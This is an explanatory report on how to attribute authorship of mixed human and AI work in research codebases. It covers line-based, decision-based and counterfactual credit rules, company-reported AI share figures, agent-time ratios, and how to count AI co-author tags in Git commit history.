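# Attributing authorship of mixed human and AI work in research codebases

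## What an AI share figure is and why mixed work is hard to count

AI developers now use their own models to build the next ones, and several publish figures for how much of the work the models do. An AI share is the fraction of a body of work, such as lines of code, experiment runs or tasks, that a stated rule credits to AI. Alphabet has told investors that AI generates 50% of the new code at Google. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* as a sign of how widely the tools have spread. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May, the company's Claude models accounted for more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase.

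It is risky to treat an AI share as a measure of how much research work AI does without human direction, as people often do, because most of the work is mixed. A person writes a prompt, a model returns code, and the person rewrites some of it, discards some and keeps the rest. Calculating a percentage requires deciding who gets credit for what, then finding records that show it.

### From a question to a result

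Chan and colleagues divide AI research and development (R&D) into four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) divide the work by job instead in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Research scientists form hypotheses, choose among ideas and interpret surprising results. Research engineers write the code, watch the runs and fix what breaks. At the time of the workshop, AI was most useful for the engineering work.

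Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing duplicate documents from the training data makes a small language model better at arithmetic. The researcher describes the experiment to a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and can save its own changes. The agent reads the existing code, writes a filter for duplicates, runs the tests and fixes whatever fails. The researcher looks at the filter and may ask for a looser definition of "duplicate" or change a few lines by hand.

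The code is kept in a repository, which holds a project's files and their history. Each saved set of changes is a commit. Most software teams keep this history with Git, whose glossary describes a commit as a single point in the history and lists an author and a committer among its contents. The author made the change and the committer stored it. A training glossary from the US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) adds a date and a message describing the change. A commit has no field for how its lines were written. A person can type them, paste them from a chatbot or have an agent write them, and the commit looks the same unless someone, or some tool, puts a note in the message.

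To add the filter to the team's shared code, the researcher or the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge one or more commits into the main version of the codebase. A colleague reads the proposal, asks for corrections and accepts it, and the filter becomes merged code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they merge, so the review is also mixed human and AI work.

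The runs come next. Each run executes the experiment once, here by training the small model with one setting of the filter. The agent launches some runs, the researcher may launch others, and a few crash. Someone then compares the runs that finish and decides which result to report. Little of this work appears in merged code. A throwaway analysis script may never reach a pull request, and a decision to drop an experiment adds no lines. Telemetry, a coding tool's logs of what it generated and what the user accepted, captures some of the missing work, but only what was done through the tool.

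This way of working is recent. By Anthropic's account, its staff typed their code until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 had agents that could write and edit whole files. Agents there now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code, Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits. When staff copied snippets, a person handled every piece of AI text that entered the codebase. With agents, people contribute instructions at the start and review at the end, neither of which consists of lines of code.

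### Who uses the figures

Companies need to know whether their checking is keeping up. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. More AI output means more code and experiments to check, while the people who might check them may have less hands-on knowledge of the codebase than before. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as the volume of code rose. A company in that position also has to decide whether to spend more on safety research and oversight tools.

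Chan and colleagues name three decisions for governments: what reporting to require of developers, whether to mandate a minimum of human involvement in AI R&D, and how to set regulatory thresholds that match the actual pace of automation. Officials now depend mostly on what companies volunteer. Toner and colleagues call these disclosures patchy and note that the transparency rules adopted by the time they wrote, chiefly the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, do little to bring out this kind of information. Some workshop participants with government experience were still wary of strict disclosure laws, which could put company lawyers in charge of conversations that now happen informally.

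To supply the missing data, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes fourteen metrics. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, three from records of daily operations, and four from facts about the organisation such as headcount and spending. The share of code that AI writes is not among them, but at least one of the metrics depends on similar information. "Oversight effectiveness" is the proportion of AI-generated outputs that turn out to have defects, broken down by how closely people reviewed them. Calculating it requires knowing which outputs are AI-generated, and Chan and colleagues concede that in practice outputs will be part human and part AI. They suggest that companies build systems to track which portions came from AI, and they point to a labelling standard proposed by Cursor, a maker of coding tools.

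Chan and colleagues also warn that companies might use different methods of attributing work to AI, which could make it misleading to compare their numbers or add them together. The companies would collect most of the data themselves, and one that feared government intervention could understate its automation. Toner and colleagues see an opposite incentive, since a company seeking investment has reason to share whatever supports its story. For the more sensitive metrics, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. They also suggest having independent third parties corroborate the companies' results.

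In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three things for the public to follow: how much of AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outside evaluators have also started checking companies' judgements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

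### Production, direction and speed

A headline number for AI's part in research could measure how much of the work AI produced, how much people directed the work, or how much faster it went. These measures can differ widely, even for one company in one year.

Anthropic's figure of more than 80% is the share of lines merged to production code that the company can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but according to a footnote in the essay, they were including scripts and experimental code, so the two percentages are shares of different bodies of code. The footnote gives two other reasons to think the lower figure is conservative. The company's system for attributing lines has gaps, and the lines it does not attribute to Claude include auto-generated code that no person wrote either. Neither figure measures who decided what the code should do. According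 to the essay, people still supply the goals, and Claude lags well behind them in choosing which goals are worth pursuing.

How much people directed the work depends on what they asked for and how often they stepped in. One engineer might give an agent a two-page specification and correct it at every turn. In a case that Anthropic describes, another engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster to investigate a live failure that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours. In both cases, AI could have written every line of the resulting commit. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring the difference by how often people review the work or intervene, and by the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship.

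Anthropic measures direction on a scale of automation levels, from 0 for no AI involvement to 5 for AI working entirely alone. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the September measurements, Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of "AI collaborates" or above, and none of the work measured was fully autonomous. Within about three months, one could truthfully have described Anthropic's automation as over 80%, 26% or zero. The first figure is a share of lines of code and the other two are shares of tasks, so they should not be subtracted from one another.

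Speed is harder still to get out of counts of code. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain in productivity, and when it polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was about four times as much output as without AI. Kwa (2026), in a personal note from inside METR, asks what the eightfold increase would imply for everything a researcher does, coding or otherwise. The simplest model in the note is a standard one from economics:

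Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β)

Here Y is the researcher's total output, q_n is the quantity of code, q_o is the quantity of all other work, and β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. If code grows by a factor of M and the other work stays the same, total output grows by a factor of M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, that factor is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

These estimates depend heavily on a line of code being worth as much as it used to be, but AI may need more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. Adjusting by a central value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4 and the gain in output to roughly 2. People also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand, some of them barely useful. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for the effect of coding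 agents alone, and says that others at METR disagree with the modelling.

Making researchers more productive speeds up the whole company by a smaller factor, because progress also depends on computing power. Under one rule of thumb that Kwa borrows, researchers who get 2.83 times as much done make research and development 1.77 times as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead estimates the company's pace from how quickly its models improve. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the result as about twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, a figure unrelated to the 80% of merged lines. Outsiders cannot rework the estimate, because Anthropic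 redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The distinction matters for policy because a threshold may concern only one of the three. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for automated R&D as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. This threshold concerns speed, so a company could merge only AI-written code and still fall short of it.

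### An invented month in a research repository

Companies publish too little about their records for outsiders to trace a figure from start to finish, so the example below is invented. It covers one month in a research repository where people work with a coding agent.

| What happened in the month | Number |
|---|---|
| Commits added to the repository | 100 |
| Lines added to the repository | 10,000 |
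| Lines the agent wrote and people kept unchanged | 7,000 |
| Lines the agent wrote and people then edited | 1,000 |
| Lines people typed | 1,200 |
| Lines that formatters and code generators produced | 800 |
| Experiment designs the agent proposed | 12 |
| Designs a researcher chose from those 12 | 3 |
| Experiment runs | 40 |
| Runs the agent launched | 36 |

The four kinds of line add up to the 10,000. A formatter rearranges the layout of code by fixed rules, and a code generator mechanically turns a template or specification into code. Neither is an AI system in the sense that matters here, and no person typed their output, so whether those 800 lines belong in the total depends on the rule for what counts as AI-produced. The 1,000 edited lines are the clearest case of mixed work because they combine an agent's draft with a person's changes. For the experiments, the agent supplied the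 designs, a researcher chose among them, and the agent then started most of the runs.

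## Deciding what counts as AI-produced

In the invented month, an agent drafted 1,000 lines that people then edited. People could agree on how those lines were written and still disagree about whether AI produced them, because the answer depends on what earns credit. Credit could go to whoever wrote the text, whoever made the decisions, or whoever is responsible if the work goes wrong. It could also depend on what would be missing without the AI.

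### Who produced the text

The simplest rule is to credit a line to AI if an AI system generated it. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% of merged code follows this rule, and Alphabet's 50% of new code appears to as well. Applying it requires no judgement about which lines matter. If a coding tool has kept logs, two people who compare the same logs with the saved code should arrive at nearly the same number.

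Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) counted this way in *SWE-chat*, across almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The developers had installed a tool that records each session and marks every line of the resulting commit as the person's or the agent's. On average, agents wrote 55.3% of the committed lines, but the agent wrote more than 99% of the lines in 41% of sessions and none in 25%. The other 34% of sessions were a mix. These developers chose to log their sessions in public, so they are early adopters, and the staff of an AI company may work differently.

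The text rule leaves out AI help that doesn't produce committed lines. In the 25% of sessions without any AI-written lines, people typed all the code they committed, while an agent explained existing code, looked for bugs or handled Git. Across the whole dataset, the most common specific request was for help understanding code, at 18.2% of prompts, while requests to create new code made up 12.1%. If an agent spends an hour tracing a fault that a person then fixes by typing one line, the rule credits only the person.

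The rule can also give AI too much credit. If the researcher studying duplicate documents specifies the whole filter, including the similarity threshold and the order of the steps, and the agent only turns this into code, the agent still gets credit for every line. The rule also counts good and bad lines equally. Baumann and colleagues found that code from sessions where agents wrote nearly everything introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per committed line as code that people wrote themselves.

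Edited lines need their own convention. One could credit a line to AI only if nobody has edited it, credit it to AI whenever an agent wrote the first draft, or split the credit by how many characters changed. Splitting can mislead, even though it sounds the fairest, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Renaming a variable may change twenty characters without affecting the experiment. If an agent writes ">" where a deduplication filter needs "<", the fix changes one character, but without it the filter keeps only the duplicates.

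### Who made the decisions

Someone who asks how much research AI does by itself probably cares more about who made the choices than about who typed the code. A decision rule credits whoever chose the goal, the method and the details. Decisions are harder to count than lines of code because someone has to identify them first.

The largest attempt to count these decisions is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier, here a language model given sorting instructions, listed all the meaningful decisions in each session and labeled each as planning or execution. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions concern which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use and which commands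 to run. The classifier then assigned each decision to the user or to Claude, which gave the user's share of the planning and of the execution for each session.

On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. These results only loosely fit a common description of agentic coding, in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it, because Claude also made nearly a third of the planning decisions.

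Merging the two numbers into a single AI share would be a mistake, because the result would depend on how finely the classifier divides the work. If the classifier lists 10 planning decisions and 10 execution decisions for a session that matches the averages, people made 7 + 2 = 9 of the 20, or 45%. If it splits the same execution work into 40 smaller decisions, people made 7 + 8 = 15 of the 50, or 30%. Even within one group, a plain share counts the choice of research question the same as the choice of a stopping point for one script.

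Anthropic also measured delegation without classifying decisions, by counting Claude's actions after each prompt. A typical session had about four rounds of prompt and response, and Claude took about ten actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command. That number was about eight in sessions where users made over 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. The two methods agree in direction, which is some reassurance that the classifier is detecting real differences in delegation.

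The same study gives a reason to count decisions rather than text. The classifiers also rated how well each user understood the task. Claude produced about 600 words of output per prompt from a typical novice and about 3,200 per prompt from an expert. If more output means more code, a rule that counts text will tend to credit AI with more of the work when the user is more skilled, which seems backwards for a measure of how little AI depends on people.

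The 70% and 20% figures may not carry over to AI research. The roughly 235,000 users came from many occupations, and the study excluded non-interactive use, in which agents run without a person typing prompts. Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity, and people presumably make fewer decisions in it. The figures could also understate people's role, because a transcript contains only the decisions people made during the session. If a team spent a morning choosing the experiment at a whiteboard, the transcript given to the classifier contains only the researcher's one instruction.

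The classifier's accuracy is also uncertain. Anthropic found that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions, which is a low standard, and says that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. It also checked one classifier against telemetry and found that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. But that check only covers the type of work in a session, and telemetry doesn't record who made the decisions.

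### What would be missing without the AI

A third approach compares what happened with what would have happened without the AI. This handles some cases where the text rule fails. The agent that traced a fault gets credit if the person would never have found it, and the agent that typed out a complete specification gets little, since the person could have typed it too.

Some AI work would not have been done without AI. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The company presumably never thought the fixes were worth that much time, or it would have assigned someone to them. All of the work was therefore additional, but valuing it at four years of an engineer's labour would be too generous.

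This rule can assign more than 100% of the credit when both parties are necessary. Suppose a result scores 100 on some scale, and the person alone would have achieved 20 and the agent alone 10. Removing the agent loses 80, so one might say that AI contributed 80% of the result. Removing the person loses 90, so by the same reasoning the person contributed 90%, for a total of 170%.

Both calculations are arithmetically correct. Of the 100, 70 exists only because people and AI worked together (100 − 20 − 10 = 70), and each calculation credits all of that 70 to one side. The two results therefore add up to 170, whereas shares must add up to the whole. A company that publishes only the first result has accurately stated what it would lose without AI, but that result is not AI's share of the work.

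The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, produces shares that add up to the total. Each party's share is the average amount it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. With two parties there are only two orders.

| Order of joining | Person adds | Agent adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, then agent | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Agent, then person | 90 | 10 | 100 |
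| Average | 55 | 45 | 100 |

In symbols, let v stand for the value that a group achieves, and suppose that nobody working at all achieves zero. Then:

Person's credit = ½ × v(person) + ½ × [v(both) − v(agent)] = ½ × 20 + ½ × (100 − 10) = 55

Agent's credit = ½ × v(agent) + ½ × [v(both) − v(person)] = ½ × 10 + ½ × (100 − 20) = 45

Another way to get the same answer is to credit each party with what it could have achieved alone and split the remaining 70 equally, which gives 20 + 35 = 55 and 10 + 35 = 45.

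This settles the double counting. The credits sum to 100, and neither party gains when someone considers its removal rather than the other's. The formula cannot establish that the person "really" did 55% of the work, because the even split of the 70 is a convention about fairness. It treats the two orders of joining as equally relevant, although in practice the researcher nearly always joins first.

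The credit also depends on work that never took place. Suppose a better agent could have achieved 30 alone, while the joint result stays at 100. The person's credit falls to ½ × 20 + ½ × 70 = 45, and the agent's rises to 55. The agent would now have the larger share, even if everything that happened in the project were the same.

The split also depends on who counts as a party, since researchers often run several agents at once. Suppose there are two interchangeable agents, so that having both is no better than having one, and the other numbers stay the same. The three parties can join in six orders. The person adds 20 in the two orders where the person comes first and 90 in the other four, which averages to about 67. The two agents share the remaining 33. AI's combined credit has fallen from 45 to 33 because each agent is now easy to replace. Treating all the agents as a single party called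 "AI" brings the credit back to 45. Both treatments are defensible, so anyone using the formula has to say which one they chose.

Finding the solo values is a bigger practical obstacle. Randomised trials can estimate what people achieve without AI, and Chan and colleagues include trials comparing people and AI systems among their metrics, though they warn that these take significantly more effort than benchmarks or surveys. Even in a good trial, "without AI" could mean without the newest model, without agents but with a chatbot, or with the tools of 2020. An agent's solo value is even harder to define. An agent does nothing until it is given a task, so someone has to decide how much instruction it can receive and still count as working alone. The Shapley value is therefore more useful for examining a single project, where people can argue about the inputs, than for producing a monthly percentage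 for a whole codebase.

### Who answers for the work

Software projects had practical reasons to settle authorship before anyone wanted to measure AI's share of the work. Somebody has to explain and repair a commit that breaks something, and users need to know who holds the rights to the code. Apache's *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, an unofficial draft of guidance for contributors to the Apache Software Foundation's open-source projects, recommends naming as author the person who made the substantive creative choices. This applies even if an AI tool drafted some of the code, provided that a person selected, edited, reviewed and integrated it. The draft cites Thaler v. Perlmutter, a March 2025 ruling in which a US federal appeals court held that only people can be authors under copyright law.

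This rule is useless for calculating an AI share, since the result is zero in every month and at every company. It is valuable because it keeps responsibility with someone who can bear it. If the duplicate filter is later found to have deleted good training data, the researcher who approved it cannot pass the blame to the agent.

Apache separates legal authorship from provenance, meaning where the code came from. A project may record provenance by adding a co-author tag naming Claude to the commit message, without asserting anything about legal authorship. The draft also mentions a proposed "ai-assisted-by" tag that would avoid the word "author". So a commit can name a person as its author and still count as AI-produced under the text rule.

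This arrangement may leave some commits without an author, though. The draft ties authorship to creative choices, and some commits now contain very few choices made by a human. Under the court's ruling, the agent cannot be the author of such a commit, and the person who clicked "merge" may not have made enough creative choices to be one either. A team that wants somebody to answer for every change would do better to assign that duty openly than to infer it from an authorship tag.

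### The same month at 70%, 80% and 87%

A company that wants a monthly number for a large codebase will usually credit text, since the other rules require transcripts, require estimates of what might have happened, or involve no calculation. The company still has to choose a unit to count, such as lines, commits, sessions or hours, and a denominator, which is the total that the AI-produced part is a fraction of.

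The invented repository gained 10,000 lines in its month. These are three ways to count them:

| Lines counted as AI-produced | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 that people kept unchanged | All 10,000 | 70% |
| 8,000, adding the 1,000 that people edited | All 10,000 | 80% |
| The same 8,000 | 9,200, leaving out lines from formatters and code generators | 87% |

The first figure is the share of new lines that remain exactly as the agent wrote them. The second is the share that the agent at least drafted. The third is the agent's share of the lines that either it or a person wrote. All three are correct. The lowest and highest differ by 17 percentage points because they measure different things, even though no line's origin is disputed.

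Leaving out the 800 mechanical lines makes sense for comparing people with AI, because neither wrote them. The argument for keeping them is that anyone with access to the repository can count all its new lines, whereas identifying a code generator's output requires another rule and creates more chances for error. Either choice has to apply to both the AI-produced count and the total. If an agent runs a formatter that rearranges 5,000 old lines, a poorly designed log might credit all of them to AI. A company that then removed formatter output only from the total could report an AI share above 100%.

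Changing the unit can matter even more than changing the denominator. In Baumann and colleagues' data, 41% of sessions count as AI-produced if the agent must have written more than 99% of the committed lines, and 75% do if any AI-written line is enough. The average share of AI-written lines is 55%, and all the sessions involved AI in some way, because the dataset contains only such sessions. Commits raise the same problem, since a single commit can contain both an agent's lines and a person's. "AI contributed to 75% of commits" is a different claim from "AI wrote 75% of the code", though a headline writer can easily turn the first into the second.

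The AI share also depends on when lines are counted. An agent may generate a line that it later replaces, or that a person deletes before saving. In the SWE-chat sessions, only 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in a commit. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 lines, of which 594 are committed, and a person writes 400, all of which are committed. The agent wrote 71% of the 1,400 lines produced, but 60% of the 994 lines committed.

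Even the survival rate depends on which lines are counted. Baumann and colleagues get 59.4% if they include the lines that agents themselves overwrote before the commit, and 65.4% if they leave them out. A rise in either number would be hard to interpret, because people kept more of the agent's code in the sessions where it wrote nearly everything, which could mean that the code was better or that nobody was checking it closely.

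Companies often don't disclose how they define or count AI-produced work. In mid-2025, Google's chief executive put AI's share of the company's code at over 30%, Microsoft's put it at 20% to 30%, and Salesforce's said that AI did up to half of all work in key functions. For *The new CEO flex*, Goldman (2025) asked the three companies how they had calculated these numbers, but their spokespeople declined to give details. Google's figure could have referred to code that AI suggested, code that programmers committed, or code that the company accepted into its products. By the calculation above, such choices can move a share by ten points or more, as much as the full range Microsoft gave.

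### Why Anthropic has given both 80% and 90%

Anthropic has been more forthcoming about its two figures, and only the higher one includes scripts and experimental code. Adding scripts could raise the share by ten points. Suppose AI wrote 80 of every 100 merged lines and all of the scripts, and there are as many lines of script as of merged code. AI then wrote 180 of every 200 lines, or 90%.

The lower figure has the advantage of counting a definite body of code. Merged lines have passed some kind of check, and they stay in the repository where an auditor could find them. Scripts may run once and disappear, so nobody can be sure how many there were. But much of a research organisation's experimental work happens in scripts, so a figure that leaves them out measures AI's part in building the company's software but misses much of its part in the research.

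If Claude wrote 80% of merged lines, people could have typed well under 20%, because the remainder also reflects the auto-generated code and attribution gaps that Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of the 20 points were auto-generated. Removing them from the total would raise Claude's share to 80 out of 95, or 84%. Counting any of Claude's lines that the company failed to trace would raise it further. "More than 80%" is therefore a lower bound on what Claude wrote.

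An earlier dispute over a 90% figure shows that the share of code written by AI can differ between teams in the same company. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Later that year he said this was now "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly.

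*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a sceptical analysis that the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research posted about seven months after the prediction, offers a way to reconcile these remarks. Redwood believed that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and closer to 50% across the company. If the teams at 90% produced a quarter of all merged lines, the other teams would need to average only about 37% for the total to come to 50%. The same kind of gap can arise at any company that treats the teams most enthusiastic about AI as representative. Redwood's figures are rough estimates based on public remarks and private conversations with employees, and the company's figure for May 2026 has long since overtaken them.

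Redwood Research also thought that the company-wide share might be closer to 90% than to 50% if it included all code that was at all useful, even scripts run only once. The gap was wider then, so closing it would have required more script code. If AI wrote 50% of merged lines, reaching 90% overall would take four lines of entirely AI-written script for every merged line (for every 100 merged lines, 50 + 400 = 450 AI-written lines out of 500).

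In judging the prediction, Redwood left out synthetic training data and the code that models write during reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Models write enormous amounts of code this way, and nobody would call it a product of the company's engineers. Redwood counted code of the kind that employees sometimes write or might otherwise have written, even if in practice they would never have got round to it. This is a sensible boundary for asking whether AI is taking over the work of engineers, and it is more explicit than anything Anthropic's leaders had offered in their interviews. But it also includes a great deal of code that is easy to generate and that people barely need. Partly for that reason, Redwood guessed that even if AI had really written 90% of the code, engineers would have become less than twice as productive.

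### Counting effort instead of code

One can also count effort rather than outputs such as lines and commits. OpenAI does this with a ratio of agent time to human time. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Before June, the total running time of its agents was less than the total working time of its people.

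An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts 3.1 agent-workdays to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. Agents that run at the same time count separately, as do the subagents they start, so the total can exceed 24 hours in a day. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), citing a later OpenAI update, reports that the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day by October.

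The August ratio does not give the AI's share of the work. Agents put in 3.1 of the 4.1 workdays, or 76%, but there is no reason to think an hour of agent time is equivalent to an hour of a person's work. If a researcher sets ten agents on the same bug and uses the first fix that works, the agents have put in ten times the effort for one result. If a new model does the same task in half the time, agent-hours fall although the AI has improved. An agent that runs all night without making progress adds more to the ratio than one that finishes in five minutes.

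The human side of the ratio depends on definitions too. OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Its records cover most use of coding agents. The ratio would be higher if the denominator included only the working time of people who run experiments, or if the records covered all agent use.

The ratio can't show what share of the research agents did, but it is still worth measuring. It shows how quickly people are handing tasks to agents, and it counts work that never becomes merged code, such as watching a training run or investigating a failure. It also matters for oversight, because a person or a monitoring system might need to check any hour of agent activity, even if it produced nothing useful.

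Another measure of effort is the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, that agents produce. OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by research activity and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. People may do nearly all the planning, but the fraction could also be small if agents did a lot of it, because a decision about what to study next may take a paragraph while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines.

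Chan and colleagues suggest two measures that don't require attributing individual lines of code. One is how researchers divide their time, which would show people moving from writing code to checking it. The other is the capital share of R&D spending, which compares spending on things like computing power with spending on people. Either measure can mislead on its own. A company that doubled its chip purchases to train a larger model would raise its capital share without automating anything, and researchers might spend less time coding because they had more meetings. Chan and colleagues accept that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, and recommend using several so that comparing them reveals the weaknesses of each.

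## Reading AI co-author tags in the commit history

A company needs records to apply any rule for crediting AI, and the easiest ones to get are already in the repository. Many coding agents add a co-author tag to the commits they make, so anyone with a copy of the repository can count the tagged commits without help from the developers or the toolmaker. However, the count depends heavily on how people have configured their tools, and each tag covers a whole commit, even if a person wrote some of the lines in it.

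### How a tag gets into a commit

Git stores each commit as a short record that points to a snapshot of the project's files and to the previous commit. The record has one line each for the author and the committer, with a name, an email address and a time, and ends with the commit message. Git takes the names from the user's settings without checking them.

Git commits have no field for co-authors, so a co-author tag is ordinary text at the end of the commit message, in a "key: value" format that Git calls a trailer. A commit message written by Anthropic's Claude Code in November 2026 might end with `Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5 <noreply@anthropic.com>`. According to Apache, the convention started at GitHub. GitHub shows anyone named in such a tag as an additional author of the commit.

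The tag is only text, so a person can add, edit or delete it before saving the commit. Removing it later is harder because changing an old commit message gives that commit and every later one a new identifier.

Most AI tags are added by the agent when it makes a commit, at the end of the message summarising the change. If the agent only edits the files and a person commits them by hand, there is normally no tag, even if the agent wrote every line.

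Some developers prefer to name the agent as the author. Tietze (2025), in *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software*, gives settings that put "Claude Code" in both the author and committer fields and turn off the co-author tag. An analyst who searched only for co-author tags would miss these commits, although they are labelled more plainly than most.

### Searching for tags, accounts and branches

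A search for AI co-authorship has to cover the author field as well as the commit message. For Claude, `git log -i --grep="co-authored-by:.*claude"` lists commits with a matching line in the message, and `git log -i --author="claude"` lists those with a matching author. The `-i` makes Git ignore letter case, which matters because Claude Code writes "Co-Authored-By" while GitHub recommends "Co-authored-by". The searches have to be run separately because Git returns only commits that match both filters when they are combined. The analyst then merges the two lists and removes duplicates.

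Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched both fields in more than 1.2 million commits from 2025, drawn from 2,168 repositories that contained configuration files for Claude, Copilot or Cursor. They looked for those three names and the names of other popular agents, and found 48,563 agent commits, about 4% of the total. Matching on the email address is safer than matching on names, which can mistake a human contributor called Claude for the agent.

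They then inspected 500 of the agent commits by hand and found that the search had identified all 500 correctly. If these were a random sample, a common rule of thumb (3 divided by the sample size) puts the error rate below 0.6% with 95% confidence. This is good evidence that a commit with an agent's name is an agent's commit. But they inspected only commits that the search had found, so the check doesn't measure how many it missed. The search found no agent commits in 949 of the 2,168 repositories (44%), despite the configuration files. Some of those projects may have set up an agent and never used it.

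Agents also leave traces outside the commit. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) collected these traces for dozens of agents in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* and roughly counted how often each appeared on GitHub on 20 October 2025. Some traces are in the names of branches, the separate lines of work that can be merged through pull requests.

| Agent | Matches in author or co-author fields | Matches in branch names |
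|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.7 million with the address `noreply@anthropic.com` | 20,700 starting with `claude/` |
| Codex | 305 with the address `codex@openai.com` | 2.1 million starting with `codex/` |
| Copilot | 190,000 with the name "Copilot" | 338,000 starting with `copilot/` |
| Cursor | 206,000 with the name "cursor" | 209,000 starting with `cursor/` |

OpenAI's Codex submitted its changes as pull requests, while Claude Code tended to sign commits, so neither commit fields nor branch names are a reliable way to compare how active the two tools were. Claude Code was almost 9,000 times as active as Codex when measured by commit fields, but Codex was about 100 times as active as Claude Code when measured by branch names.

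Branch names are weaker evidence than signatures, since anyone can name a branch `codex/something`. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, began with about 4.6 million pull requests that looked like the work of agents. They kept only those with text that the agent adds to the pull request or an account that the vendor controls, such as the bot account of the coding agent Devin. They excluded 38% of the candidates, and for 96.9% of those the only evidence was the branch name. Many of the excluded pull requests may still have been agent work, since Codex rarely signed its commits. A stricter rule misses more agent work but mistakes less human work for it, so researchers who publish a count should state which rule they used.

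The search terms also go out of date. Robbes and colleagues searched for Codex commits using `codex@openai.com`, but the default tag in OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* from May 2026 uses `noreply@openai.com`. Anyone who reused the older list would miss these tags. Robbes and colleagues expected this kind of problem and keep their list in a public repository for others to update.

### When several commits become one

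Many teams "squash" a pull request when they merge it, which replaces its commits with a single commit containing all the changes. The new commit has one author and one message. Depending on the hosting site and project settings, the message may include the tags from all the original commits or only a title.

Suppose a pull request has five commits totaling 500 lines, and an agent made one of them, with 20 lines. Before squashing, the tagged commit accounts for 20% of the commits and 4% of the lines. After squashing, there is one commit of 500 lines, with or without a tag, so the AI share is either 100% or 0%. An auditor can avoid this by reading the original commits from the pull request, if the hosting site still has them. Otherwise, the best option is to find out when each team began squashing and avoid comparing tag counts from before and after that date.

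### What the tools add by default

Claude Code adds a co-author tag to its commits by default. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, the tag names the model in use, or the subagent's model if a subagent makes the commit. Pull request descriptions get a separate line saying that Claude Code generated them. Users can reword or remove either one, for themselves or for everyone who works on a repository. They can also write an instruction about attribution, which Claude Code tells the model to follow instead of the default. An organisation can prevent this by setting the tag in its centrally managed settings, which would be wise if it wants to count tags.

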